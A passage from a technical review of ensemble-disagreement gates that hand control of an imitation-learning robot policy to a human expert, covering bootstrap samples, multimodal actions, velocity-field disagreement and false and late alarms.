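Training on bootstrap samples tends to make neural network ensembles worse. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that ensembles of image classifiers were less accurate with bootstrap samples than with random starting weights alone. The researchers also trained networks on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the full dataset. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the main cause was the loss of data. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also reports that bootstrap samples made ensembles worse in every experiment.

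Bootstrap resampling leaves each ensemble member with fewer distinct training examples, which may explain why it does harm. But in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for this loss and still found no benefit over simpler baselines.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) describes a milder form of resampling in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Each ensemble member received a random 75% of the recorded experience, and performance fell in the environments tested. The paper leaves the cause open, because the members also had less data in each training step.

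*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) objects that the evidence of Nixon and colleagues comes from small ensembles, problems with little noise, and tests that score each prediction separately. The separate scoring matters little here, because a gate also evaluates one state at a time. The low noise matters more, because bootstrap samples mainly reveal uncertainty from scatter in the data, and a person steering a robot with a keyboard produces plenty of scatter.

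These studies mostly measured prediction quality or reward. Slightly worse policies could be acceptable for a gate if their disagreement better separated familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Hoque and colleagues did not test this, since neither of their ablations removes the bootstrap samples. Until someone tests it, the evidence favors training every member on all the data when the networks are flexible and there are a few thousand training pairs.

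### Forcing the members apart

Members can also have different architectures, such as different numbers of layers. Their behavior is then less likely to be alike in states between and beyond those in the demonstrations. But if one architecture fits the expert's actions less well than the others, the members will disagree in familiar states too.

A more direct method rewards disagreement during training, for instance by subtracting a multiple of the members' variance from the training error. The squared error of the members' mean action equals their average squared error minus their variance, so more variance would improve the mean action if the members got no worse, but they usually do get worse. For a gate, the reward also has to apply outside the demonstrated states, because otherwise it raises disagreement on the demonstrated states, where it should be low.

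*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles of neural network classifiers. Methods that increased diversity by making individual members worse could improve ensembles of small networks, but they harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity often did not harm the large-network ensembles. Mixing architectures need not make any member worse, but it still meant passing up more powerful members, which the paper suggests using even if they are less diverse.

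Robot policies can be on either side of this divide. Menda and colleagues' HalfCheetah networks have only 16 units per layer, while Römer and colleagues' robot arm policy has 550 million parameters. The advice also concerns prediction quality. More powerful members would make fewer mistakes, but if they also agreed more often when they were wrong, the gate would miss a larger share of them.

### Is the disagreement redundant?

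In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) question whether disagreement provides any information that a single network lacks. They studied image classifiers, which give each possible class a probability. As with continuous actions, an ensemble's total uncertainty is the variance among its members plus their average uncertainty. A member's uncertainty is zero if it gives one class a probability of 100%, and it grows as the probabilities spread over more classes.

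They tested 13 ensembles on familiar images and on images from other sources or with added blur, fog and similar corruptions. The variance was higher on the unfamiliar images, as the usual explanation predicts. But when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the differences in variance were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images only because their individual members were less certain about them.

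If robot policies behave in the same way, ensemble members would disagree as much in a familiar state where each is unsure as in an unfamiliar one. A gate based on their disagreement would therefore not respond specifically to unfamiliar states. A single policy that outputs its own uncertainty might also replace the ensemble.

The result may not carry over. In EnsembleDAgger, each member proposes one action without any measure of confidence, so disagreement is the only signal available. Also, the unfamiliar images showed the same classes of object as the training images, whereas a robot can get into situations that resemble nothing in its training data.

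Experiments by Römer and colleagues suggest that an ensemble does help with robots. They compared the disagreement between two policies with the spread of actions sampled from a single policy. With each of three pretrained policies, disagreement tracked failure rates across tasks better, with rank correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44, compared with 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29 for the spread. However, they did not test the alternative that Abe and colleagues recommend, a single larger network with the ensemble's accuracy.

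*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested a different way of adding variety by replacing each ensemble member with a Bayesian network, which represents a range of possible weights instead of one set. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones consistently did better on familiar data. This result doesn't show which kind would be better at detecting unfamiliar states.

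### Errors that every member shares

Adding members makes the estimate of their variance more accurate, but the variance itself can be misleading. Suppose that each member's error in a state has an average square of v, and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The average squared error of their mean action is then

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

while the variance among the members is, on average, v × (1 − ρ). The shared part of the error is missing from the variance because it moves all the members in the same direction.

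If v is 1 and ρ is 0.8, five members have a variance of 0.2 on average, but the squared error of their mean action is 0.84. With 100 members, the variance is still 0.2 on average and the squared error is 0.80. The larger ensemble estimates the variance more precisely, but the variance still understates the error. With a variance threshold of 0.3, five members would sometimes trigger a takeover by chance, while 100 almost never would.

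A lower threshold would solve the problem if ρ were the same in every state, but ρ may be much higher in some states than in others. For instance, if no member trained on an example of a wet floor, they may all choose the same unsafe speed. New starting weights and bootstrap samples can't supply the missing example. Different architectures may help when the error comes from the network's design, but not when the cameras don't capture something the policies need.

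### Members that share a pretrained network

Many current robot policies consist of a large pretrained network, called the backbone, and a smaller action head. The backbone turns camera images and instructions into a list of numbers, called features, and the head turns these features into actions. Pretraining several backbones usually takes too much compute, so Römer and colleagues instead fine-tune one pretrained policy several times, with the data in a different random order each time. Even two of these fine-tuned policies disagreed enough to be useful.

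Freezing the backbone and training several heads takes less compute because the backbone runs only once per observation, but every member receives the same features. If the backbone gives an unfamiliar state the same features as a familiar one, all the heads will respond as they do in the familiar state. For example, if the features don't encode a glass door, every head will output actions that drive through it, however many heads there are.

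Small heads also change the case for bootstrap samples, which may be useful for linear heads on a frozen backbone even though they tend to harm full networks. Suppose each head is a single linear layer, trained to convergence on squared error, and all the heads share the same data, which is varied enough to determine all their weights. They then reach the same solution whatever their starting weights. *Why M Heads are Better than One* notes that random starting weights produce too little diversity in such simple models, so resampling is usually worthwhile despite the data it loses. Fixed random prior functions are another option, but if they too receive only the backbone's features, they can't restore information that the backbone has discarded.

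He and colleagues show that training only the last layer can give proper posterior draws. But that posterior treats the features as fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether they are the right ones.

Two experiments by Römer and colleagues suggest that this omission matters. In one, they created a second ensemble member by adding random noise to a trained policy's weights. When they added noise only to the action head, balanced accuracy in detecting failures was at most 0.62. When they also added it to the backbone, accuracy rose to between 0.66 and 0.68 at suitable noise levels. A separately fine-tuned second member reached 0.70 under the same conditions. This evidence is indirect because they added noise to the head instead of training a new one.

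In the other experiment, they estimated a posterior for the last layer alone and drew the second ensemble member from it. Disagreement with this member was a much worse predictor of task success than disagreement with a separately fine-tuned policy. Fitting the posterior also took longer, about five hours compared with 30 minutes for fine-tuning another policy.

Shared layers may also explain why the doubt rule had so little effect in Kobayashi's tests of EnsembleDAgger, although the threshold may just have been too high.

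## What happens when several different actions are right?

Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly has one way of doing things, but many experts have several. A person may grasp a cup from the side or from above, or pick up either of two blocks first, and either choice works. In such states, the variance among ensemble members can cause a false alarm or fail to warn of a crash, depending on the kind of policy.

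### Two routes around an obstacle

Suppose a robot drives straight toward an obstacle. The expert has passed it many times, half on the left (a steering action of −1) and half on the right (1), so the demonstrations cover this state well.

If each policy outputs a single action and trains on squared error, as in EnsembleDAgger, the average error of an action a in this state is

½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1,

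which is smallest at a = 0. A well-trained member therefore steers straight ahead. So do the others, which makes their variance zero, and the doubt rule lets the learner drive into the obstacle. More demonstrations only bring the members closer to zero.

Other policies may commit to one side, for example because each trained mostly on one driver's demonstrations. If each of five members is equally likely to favor either side, all five agree only one time in 16. Otherwise their variance is 0.64 or 0.96, higher than any doubt threshold that Menda and colleagues used. The gate then calls the expert, even though the state is familiar and any one member would have steered safely around the obstacle.

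This is a false alarm if the robot would have carried out a single member's action. But EnsembleDAgger carries out the average of the members' actions. The average of three 1s and two −1s is 0.2, and with that action the robot may still hit the obstacle.

The discrepancy rule also has trouble here. If the expert steers right and the learner steers straight ahead and crashes, the squared difference is 1. If the learner steers left instead, the squared difference is 4, so the rule scores this correct action as four times worse than the crash.

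### Policies that can represent both routes

Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid the averaging problem by turning random noise into a sequence of actions. Different noise can lead to different routes. Römer and colleagues report that large robot policies have largely converged on flow matching.

A flow-matching policy starts with a list of random numbers, one for each number in the planned action sequence. The network receives this list, the observation and a time s that runs from 0 to 1. It outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which to move each number. Perhaps ten small steps turn the list into an action sequence. During training, the algorithm mixes noise x₀ with a recorded action sequence x₁ to get (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁, and the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀ from the mixture. Diffusion policies are similar but learn to remove noise a little at a time.

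In the two-route state, an ideal flow-matching policy turns positive starting noise into 1 and negative noise into −1. It is also trained with squared error, but it learns average velocities instead of average finished actions. At s = 0, the average velocity points to the middle. Later, a partly formed action that leans right most likely came from a recorded action that went right, so the average velocity points right.

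Disagreement is harder to measure when each policy in the ensemble can generate different actions for the same state. Suppose two members have both learned to take either of two routes with equal probability, steering −1 for one and 1 for the other. If each generates one action, they choose opposite routes half the time, so the average distance between their actions is 1. Now suppose that in an unfamiliar state one member always steers 0.2 and the other always steers −0.2. The distance is only 0.4, even though the members have learned different behavior in this state and the same behavior in the first.

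Generating more actions per member doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 1 more accurate. The distance still combines the variety in the expert's actions, which both members have learned, with the effect of what the members haven't learned.

Starting both members from the same noise removes most of the problem, because they then usually take the same route. But the noise value at which they switch between left and right may differ slightly. If one member switches at 0 and the other at 0.05, about 2% of starting values lead to opposite routes. These cases add 0.08 to the average squared distance, half as much as the real disagreement in the unfamiliar state (0.16).

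### Entropy instead of variance

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a system that generates many action sequences from a single policy for the same observation and measures their entropy. For each planned time step, FIPER divides the space of gripper positions into cells, finds the share of samples in each cell, and calculates the entropy of these shares in the same way as for votes. It then adds up the entropies for all steps.

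Suppose the cells in the steering example are 0.125 wide. In the familiar state, half the samples lie close to −1 and half close to 1, so they fill two cells and have an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 1. In a state where the policy has learned nothing useful, the samples might spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, filling eight cells. Their entropy is then 3 bits, but their variance is only 0.08. The familiar state is therefore far more uncertain when measured by variance, while entropy correctly ranks it as less uncertain.

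This works if the right actions form a few tight clusters, which the paper says is usual in imitation learning. But entropy still rises with the number of clusters. One of the paper's tasks allows six arrangements of three blocks, and six equally likely clusters have an entropy of 2.6 bits, almost as much as the confused policy in the example. The paper also acknowledges that varied demonstrations can raise the alarm threshold and so cause missed failures. A single policy's entropy can be high because of this variety or because of a lack of data, and the value doesn't show which.

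Across five tasks, entropy alone averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in predicting failure, compared with 0.68 for STAC, a score that measures how much a policy's successive plans contradict each other. In the three simulated tasks, where the robot often had several right ways to proceed, entropy detected 76% to 99% of failures and STAC detected fewer than half. But entropy raised false alarms in 39% to 57% of successful attempts, compared with 4% to 14% for STAC, so its higher detection rate was partly due to a more sensitive alarm. None of the four baselines was the variance of the sampled actions, so the case against variance rests on the argument above.

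### Comparing velocities at the same point

Römer and colleagues return to an ensemble but compare the members' velocities instead of their finished actions. They call the resulting score velocity-field disagreement.

They want to estimate the mutual information between the action and the ensemble member, which is zero if all members have learned the same distribution of actions, even if that distribution includes several routes. It equals the average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) over the members, where pᵢ is member i's distribution and p̄ is the average of all the members' distributions. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q assigns less probability to samples from p.

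The average distribution p̄ is awkward to work with, so the next step replaces it with pairs of members. Because the divergence is a convex function of its second argument, the mutual information I satisfies

I ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

for an ensemble of M members. If one member goes left 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, the mutual information is 0.15 bits and the bound is 0.32 bits. The bound can be much looser than this. With two members, the mutual information never exceeds 1 bit, but the bound grows without limit as the members' actions stop overlapping. An alarm can tolerate this, because it mainly needs the score to rise with disagreement.

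Calculating the divergence directly would still be too slow, because a flow-matching policy generates actions without giving their probabilities. Römer and colleagues therefore prove an identity that needs only velocities:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁(x, s) − u₂(x, s)‖² ds.

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two members' velocities, and E is the average over the partly formed actions x that member 1 produces at time s.

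The proof follows the divergence from s = 0 to s = 1. The divergence starts at zero because both members begin with the same noise distribution. Its growth rate is the average product of two differences between the members, one in velocity and one in the gradient of the log probability. For the type of flow used here, that gradient is (s·u − x)/(1 − s). The difference in gradients is therefore s/(1 − s) times the difference in velocities, so the product is the weighted square in the formula.

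The identity holds in a simple case where both members' actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 0.4 apart. The integral is 0.08, and the standard formula for the divergence, half the squared distance between the means, gives the same value.

To compute the score, member 1 generates an action in N steps. At each step, member 2 receives the same observation and the same partly formed action, and the system squares the distance between their velocities. It repeats this for several noise samples and for every ordered pair of members:

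score = 1/(M(M − 1)N) · Σ_{i≠j} Σₛ s/(1 − s) · E‖uᵢ(x, s) − uⱼ(x, s)‖².

With ten steps, the weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the first step, 1 at the sixth and 9 at the last, so disagreement about a nearly finished action counts most. In an ablation on failure detection, leaving out late steps reduced accuracy more than leaving out early ones, which supports this weighting.

In the two-route state, both members receive the same right-leaning action and agree on where to move it, so the score is close to zero. If one member had never learned the route on the right, it would move the action back to the left, and the score would be high.

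### How well the score detects failures

In most experiments, Römer and colleagues used two members, which for the large policies were fine-tuned copies of one pretrained policy.

The most direct test of their idea compares how well three measures of disagreement track failure rates across tasks. Velocity-field disagreement had the rank correlations given earlier for three pretrained policies (0.71, 0.53 and 0.44). A score based on the variance of finished actions that start from the same noise had correlations of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.27, and the distance between independently generated actions had correlations of 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12.

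The two-route argument predicts this order. But the correlations come from the first observation of each attempt, and a gate has to work throughout the attempt.

They compared velocity-field disagreement with four scores that need no ensemble for detecting failure during an attempt. For each detector, they took the highest score from each of 10 or 20 successful attempts per task and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. Push-T simulates pushing a T-shaped block under familiar conditions. LIBERO-Plus simulates household tasks with changes such as a moved camera or different lighting. The tests on a real arm had unfamiliar objects in the background. The table gives balanced accuracy.

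| Score | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Observation novelty (logpZO) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Observation novelty (RND-OE) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Contradiction between successive plans (STAC) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The average is 8 percentage points higher than the best baseline's, but the lead on the real arm is only 3 points. There, velocity-field disagreement detected 60% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful attempts, while logpZO detected 90% of failures and raised false alarms in 51% of successful ones. For a robot that could injure someone, logpZO might be the better choice despite its false alarms, because it misses fewer failures. On Push-T, velocity-field disagreement detected only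 38% of failures.

Running the second member also takes time. With the policy used on the real arm, generating an action took 170 milliseconds, and the standard version of the score added 89 milliseconds. A version that compares the members at a single step, using one noise sample, added 32 milliseconds but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.70. With four members, the standard version added 251 milliseconds.

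### Can a single policy replace the ensemble?

Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coherent Moment Propagation* that extra copies of a large policy take too much compute to train and too much space to store, so they estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single copy. For the robot policy SmolVLA, an extra copy took 6.5 GPU-hours to train and 1.2 gigabytes to store. Their estimate took 1.8 GPU-hours to prepare and 75 megabytes to store.

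The method begins with a Laplace approximation for the policy's last layer. This is a normal distribution over the layer's weights, centered on their trained values and wider in directions where a change would hardly increase the training error. One could draw many sets of weights from it, generate an action with each set from the same starting noise, and measure the variance of the actions. Using the same noise keeps most of the variation in the expert's own actions from adding to this variance.

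Coherent Moment Propagation approximates the same variance without all these draws. It carries a mean and a covariance through the steps that turn noise into an action. It adapts its equations from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity over time.

An earlier method, BayesDiff, does something similar, but its uncertainty estimate shrinks as the policy takes more steps to generate an action. Suppose an error in the weights adds δ to the velocity at every step. Each of T steps then moves the action δ/T too far, so the finished action is off by δ. If δ has variance v, the finished action should also have variance v. BayesDiff treats the error at each step as independent of the earlier ones, so each step adds a variance of v/T² and the total is v/T, which is a tenth of the correct variance when there are ten steps.

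Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that BayesDiff's variance has an upper bound proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, even when the error varies from step to step. Their method avoids this shrinkage by also tracking the covariance between the partly formed action and the weights. In a small test with two clusters of right answers and 100 steps, BayesDiff's estimate was 1/46 of the variance measured from 4,000 draws, while the new method's estimate was within 1% of the measured variance.

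Lowering a gate's threshold would compensate for uniform shrinkage, but BayesDiff also ranked observations wrongly. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues took the observations with the highest and lowest uncertainty, as estimated from 6,000 draws, and checked how many each method put in the right group. BayesDiff placed at most 40% correctly, and its ranking changed with the number of steps. The two versions of the new method placed between 77% and 93% correctly.

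These tests show that the method calculates the last layer's uncertainty correctly, but not that this reflects the policy's uncertainty, since the layer's inputs may lack whatever makes an observation unfamiliar. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues try to reduce this problem by connecting the policy's image and language features to the last layer with weights of zero. The actions stay the same, but uncertainty about the new weights makes the estimate more sensitive to the observation. In ten simulated tasks, vaguer instructions raised the estimated uncertainty with these extra inputs but hardly changed it without them.

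Trained ensembles detected failures better than the new method where Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested both. On three simulated tasks with displaced objects or grippers, velocity-field disagreement between two trained policies had a balanced accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the better version of the new method. These small policies each took less than an hour to train, so training an ensemble took little time. On nine tasks with a much larger policy, the new method reached 0.79 and the best other single-policy estimate reached 0.77. That test included no trained ensemble, so it doesn't show which approach detects failures better in the large policies that motivate the method.

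The single-policy method did better at choosing demonstrations for fine-tuning SmolVLA. It improved success by 3.5 percentage points over random selection, more than a two-member ensemble did. Without the extra inputs, it gave no improvement, and several other single-policy estimates came close to its 3.5-point gain once they had the same inputs. The extra inputs therefore seem to explain more of the gain than the corrected variance does.

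The method saves training and storage but runs more slowly. Its better version took 3.4 seconds per decision with SmolVLA and 1.9 seconds with the larger policy. Römer and colleagues' second ensemble member added less than a tenth of a second with SmolVLA, although on a different graphics processor and with shorter action sequences. Several seconds per decision is acceptable for choosing demonstrations but far too slow for a gate that must stop a moving arm.

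### Alarms without takeovers

None of these experiments called an expert during a run. FIPER only predicts failure, and its paper mentions asking an expert as one possible response. Römer and colleagues and Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues detect failures in recorded attempts and choose demonstrations. (Diff-DAgger, by Lee and colleagues, does hand control from a diffusion policy to an expert, but its signal is the policy's own training loss instead of an ensemble.)

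To choose demonstrations, Römer and colleagues score the first observation from many starting situations. They request full demonstrations mostly for the tasks with the highest average scores. On a real arm, they graded each attempt, giving partial credit for completed stages of the task. After 150 demonstrations, the policy averaged 47%, compared with 39% when they chose the demonstrations at random. This is good evidence that disagreement can show where a policy needs more data, even when the expert has several ways of doing a task.

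The success of a takeover also depends on timing. When velocity-field disagreement detected a failure on the real arm, the alarm came on average after about half the duration of the task's longest attempt. By then, some of the failing attempts may already have been beyond recovery.

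## How often does it miss dangerous states that look familiar?

No one seems to have measured this directly. Published tests count all missed failures together, whether or not the state looked familiar. In the most detailed test, a five-policy ensemble raised no alarm in 0% to 78% of failing episodes, depending on the task.

### Alarms and failures over 100 episodes

Lee and colleagues ran the test with Diff-DAgger, which replaces the ensemble with a signal from a single diffusion policy. The signal is the policy's training loss, the squared error it makes in separating recorded actions from added noise. While the robot runs, Diff-DAgger calculates the same loss on the plan the policy generates. It adds noise to the plan 512 times in varying amounts and averages the network's errors into one reading. In most tasks, the expert takes over after two consecutive readings above the 99th percentile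 of the losses on the training data.

Diffusion loss and ensemble variance differ in a toy navigation problem where two paths lead around a circle to a goal, one clockwise and one counterclockwise. Where the paths divide, the ensemble members predict different directions, but the diffusion loss stays low because the network has learned both routes and can remove the noise from either. The loss rises when the robot is far from both paths.

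For the main test, Lee and colleagues trained policies on camera images in simulation until they succeeded in about half their attempts. The robot then ran 100 episodes per task without help, while the system recorded whether each gate would have fired. In the table, the first figure is the share of failing episodes with an alarm, and the second is the share of successful episodes without one.

| Task | Ensemble variance | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
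|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking a cube | 81% / 31% | 95% / 21% | 88% / 77% |
| Pushing, one expert | 100% / 11% | 100% / 2% | 83% / 92% |
| Pushing, two experts | 29% / 90% | 58% / 66% | 100% / 52% |
| Plugging in a charger | 22% / 27% | 26% / 31% | 68% / 82% |

The share of failures flagged means little without the share of successes flagged, because a gate that always fires detects every failure. In stacking, the ensemble flagged 81% of the failures but also 69% of the successes. In pushing with one expert, it flagged all the failures and 89% of the successes. It missed few failures in these tasks mainly because it fired in most episodes.

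Pushing with two experts had the opposite result. The ensemble flagged only 29% of failures and 10% of successes. One expert preferred to turn the object clockwise and the other counterclockwise, and Lee and colleagues suspect that these diverging plans raised the action variance in the training data. The threshold is a percentile of that variance, so it rose too, and the variance in unfamiliar states no longer exceeded it. This happened even with the threshold lowered to the 90th percentile for this task.

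The 78% of failures missed in the plugging task is unreliable. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two shares, so it must lie between them. But the reported accuracy is 37% for the ensemble, above both its shares, and 21% for ThriftyDAgger, below both. At least one number in each row must be wrong.

The results also call for caution because Lee and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals. All the methods used the same percentile and number of consecutive readings, but a setting that suits the diffusion loss may not suit variance. They also all used diffusion policies, whose generated actions can differ even when the ensemble members have learned the same behavior, so the results may be different for the single-action networks in EnsembleDAgger.

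The misses may also have harmed training. In the plugging task, with equal numbers of demonstrations, the policy trained with the ensemble gate succeeded in 37% of attempts, compared with 49% for behavior cloning and 84% for Diff-DAgger. In the pushing task with two experts, the ensemble gate also did worse than behavior cloning (59% compared with 71%). With one expert, where the gate had missed no failures, it did better than behavior cloning (81% compared with 72%).

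Diff-DAgger was also faster. In the pushing task, one round of training, threshold setting and running took 0.54 hours with Diff-DAgger and about 4.2 hours (7.8 times as long) with the ensemble. Setting the threshold took 48 times as long with the ensemble, because all five policies had to generate actions for the whole training set. Generating and checking an action took 3.8 times as long.

### Evidence from more familiar conditions

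The Push-T test by Römer and colleagues comes closer to isolating familiar states, because the robot worked under conditions like those in training. Velocity-field disagreement missed most of the failures in this test and was less accurate than in the tests with changed cameras, lighting or backgrounds. This would be expected if disagreement mostly detects unfamiliarity, but the tasks and policies also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Römer and colleagues also warn that some situations may look simple but still be hard for the policy, for example because of complicated contact between objects.

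Even a low failure rate in familiar states can account for most failures, because a trained robot spends most of its time there. Suppose a car has the collision rates from Kelly and colleagues' driving test (0.6 per kilometer after low-disagreement starts and 7.5 after high-disagreement ones) and drives 95% of its distance from low-disagreement states. For each kilometer driven overall, low-disagreement states would then contribute 0.57 collisions and high-disagreement states 0.375. About 60% of collisions would begin in states where the gate doesn't trigger a takeover, so perfect takeovers in high-disagreement states would prevent only 40%. The 95% is invented, and the measured rates come from starts close to stationary cars, so this example illustrates the problem without estimating its size on real roads.

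### How false alarms add up

Lowering the threshold reduces misses, but false alarms increase quickly because the gate takes many readings per episode. If each of 100 independent readings has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Correlation between readings lowers this chance. It would be about 10% if the readings came in ten independent blocks of ten identical values.

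If an episode has 100 independent readings, keeping false alarms to 5% of episodes would require the chance of a false alarm on each reading to be about 0.05%. Only one or two of the 2,687 state-action pairs in the ring-and-peg demonstrations would lie above such a threshold, which is too few to set it accurately.

This arithmetic may not explain all the false alarms in Lee and colleagues' pushing task with one expert. In that task, a single reading above the 99th percentile triggered the ensemble gate, and the gate fired in 89% of successful episodes. The expert needed about 66 steps on average. With one independent reading per step, a 1% rate would cause a false alarm in only 48% of episodes of that length. Either the robot took much longer than the expert, or its successful runs exceeded the threshold more often than the training data did.

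*TimelyDAgger* instead sets its threshold per episode. It takes the highest reading from each of a set of successful runs and uses a high percentile of these maxima, which accounts for the number of readings per episode. But successful runs can only be used to control false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a formal guarantee of detecting failures would also require data from failed runs.

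In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) measured how much human control different gates lead to. Their own method draws ten candidate plans from a diffusion policy, predicts their outcomes with a learned model of the environment, and uses a vision-language model to choose a plan that fits the instruction. A human takes over only if no plan fits. If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot asks a question, which counts as one step of human control. The table gives the share of a run under human control, averaged over 40 runs.

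| Task | EnsembleDAgger | Human-run gate | Yuan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin, real arm | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Block into a hole, real arm | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Nut onto a peg, simulation | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.058 |

In block insertion, EnsembleDAgger used over four times as much human control as a person watching the robot considered necessary. False alarms probably account for part of the excess, since the demonstrations covered two bins, two holes or two ways to place the nut, which can make ensemble members disagree in familiar states. But the rates of human control combine the number of takeovers with their length, and they don't measure how many failures each gate missed. They also count a question as one step, which favors the method that asks questions.

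Li and colleagues report that ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often raised alarms during successful attempts on a real robot arm. The frequency can be calculated from one of their scores, which is the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of attempts with an alarm. For block stacking after two rounds of ThriftyDAgger, the score was 0.513 over 20 attempts. Only success in all 20 with an alarm in 19 gives this number. The policy could complete 11 of the 20 alone, so at least 10 of those 11 had a false alarm. Disagreement may not have caused them all, because ThriftyDAgger also has a risk alarm.

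### Alarms that come too late

When a test counts alarms per episode, an alarm counts as a success even if it comes after the damage. Lee and colleagues show three plugging episodes in which the charger slips in the gripper or the robot gets stuck. Diff-DAgger called the expert promptly, at 9.1 seconds. Under ThriftyDAgger, the robot kept trying to plug in the slipping charger and dropped it before the gate fired at 14.7 seconds. The ensemble gate never fired, and the expert took over when time ran out at 25 seconds.

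A monitor can detect most failures and still raise its alarms late. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests monitors that use a policy network's internal activations instead of an ensemble. In one comparison, a monitor detected 99% of failures, but its median alarm came 10 time steps after the failure began. In two groups of simulated tasks, between 7% and 38% of alarms came before the failure began, depending on the monitor and the group. Ensemble gates need the same test, with the start of each failure marked.

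Late takeovers also produce poor training data. *TimelyDAgger* compares training methods across 15 combinations of simulated task and policy. To simulate a human deciding when to take over, it used a program that took over only after a predefined failure condition was met. With the same number of expert actions, policies trained this way did worse than policies trained on ordinary full demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations. A takeover that starts after a mistake doesn't show how to avoid that mistake. In the paper's real task, inserting a cable connector, an expert who took over late had to realign the connector before trying again.

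The paper's remedy is to adjust the threshold after each takeover. Its gate monitors the features that a vision-language-action model passes to its action generator, and triggers a takeover when they lie too far outside the patterns in successful demonstrations. The system then compares the expert's first movements with the robot's most recent ones. If the expert reverses the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late, so the system lowers the threshold. If the expert doesn't reverse it and the robot would have chosen the same actions as the expert, the takeover probably came too early, so the system raises the threshold.

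This rule leaves the threshold unchanged after an episode without a takeover, so if the gate never triggers during a failure, it will be no more likely to trigger the next time. The paper also has no ensemble baseline, so it's unclear how well the adjustment would work with ensemble disagreement.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and delay for a different signal, a pretrained model's estimate from video of how far the task has progressed. The gate fires if the estimate drops sharply or stops rising. On four simulated tasks, settings with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.80 could fire after 18% to 22% of the time limit, averaged over failing episodes. Reaching 0.95 meant waiting for 30% to 45% of the limit. If help is useful only in the first third of a task, the more accurate setting could be worse because it may fire too late.

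### Failures without disagreement

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) distinguishes erratic failures from consistent ones, in which the policy keeps taking actions that don't solve the task. It detects erratic failures from changes in the policy's action distribution over time. A consistent failure can occur without disagreement if every ensemble member has learned the same unsuitable behavior, so the paper uses a vision-language model to detect a lack of progress. This detects failures as they happen rather than before. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes that combining the two detectors could increase false alarms.

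The members of an ensemble can agree on a bad action in a familiar state, or in a new state where they happen to respond alike. The gate can't distinguish these new states from familiar ones.

### Too little room for error

Bottleneck states, where the task tolerates little error, are the best-documented cause of missed failures, including the collisions that Oh and Matsubara observed in narrow passages. These failures can occur even when the policies' errors are no larger than usual. Suppose a robot positions a plug with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 millimeter, and its policies disagree by about as much. In open space, an error of 20 millimeters might be harmless, but if the socket tolerates only 0.5 millimeters, the plug misses 62% of the time. Disagreement is the same in both places, so no single threshold can trigger a takeover at the socket but not in open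 space.

The usual remedy is a separate estimate of risk. On the ring-and-peg task, Hoque and colleagues' risk alarm flagged states in which the ring was wedged against the side of the peg. In cable routing, it flagged states in which the cable was close to all four obstacles. But a risk estimate has to learn from outcomes, so if the robot has never failed in a certain bottleneck, the estimate has no example of failure there. Collecting such examples may be unacceptable on a machine that could hurt someone. EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule works without examples of failure, but it requires an expert who is already watching.

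### A wrong assumption that all members share

The earlier example with lines fitted to 21 demonstrated states shows how a shared assumption can cause a miss. Suppose the expert's action equals s throughout the demonstrated range from −1 to 1, keeps rising until s = 1.5, then falls back to 0 at s = 3. Similarly, a driver might steer harder as the car drifts but ease off once a sharp turn would make it skid.

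The fitted lines keep rising and average 3 at s = 3, where the correct action is 0. Their standard deviation there is only 0.11, so the error is about 27 times the standard deviation.

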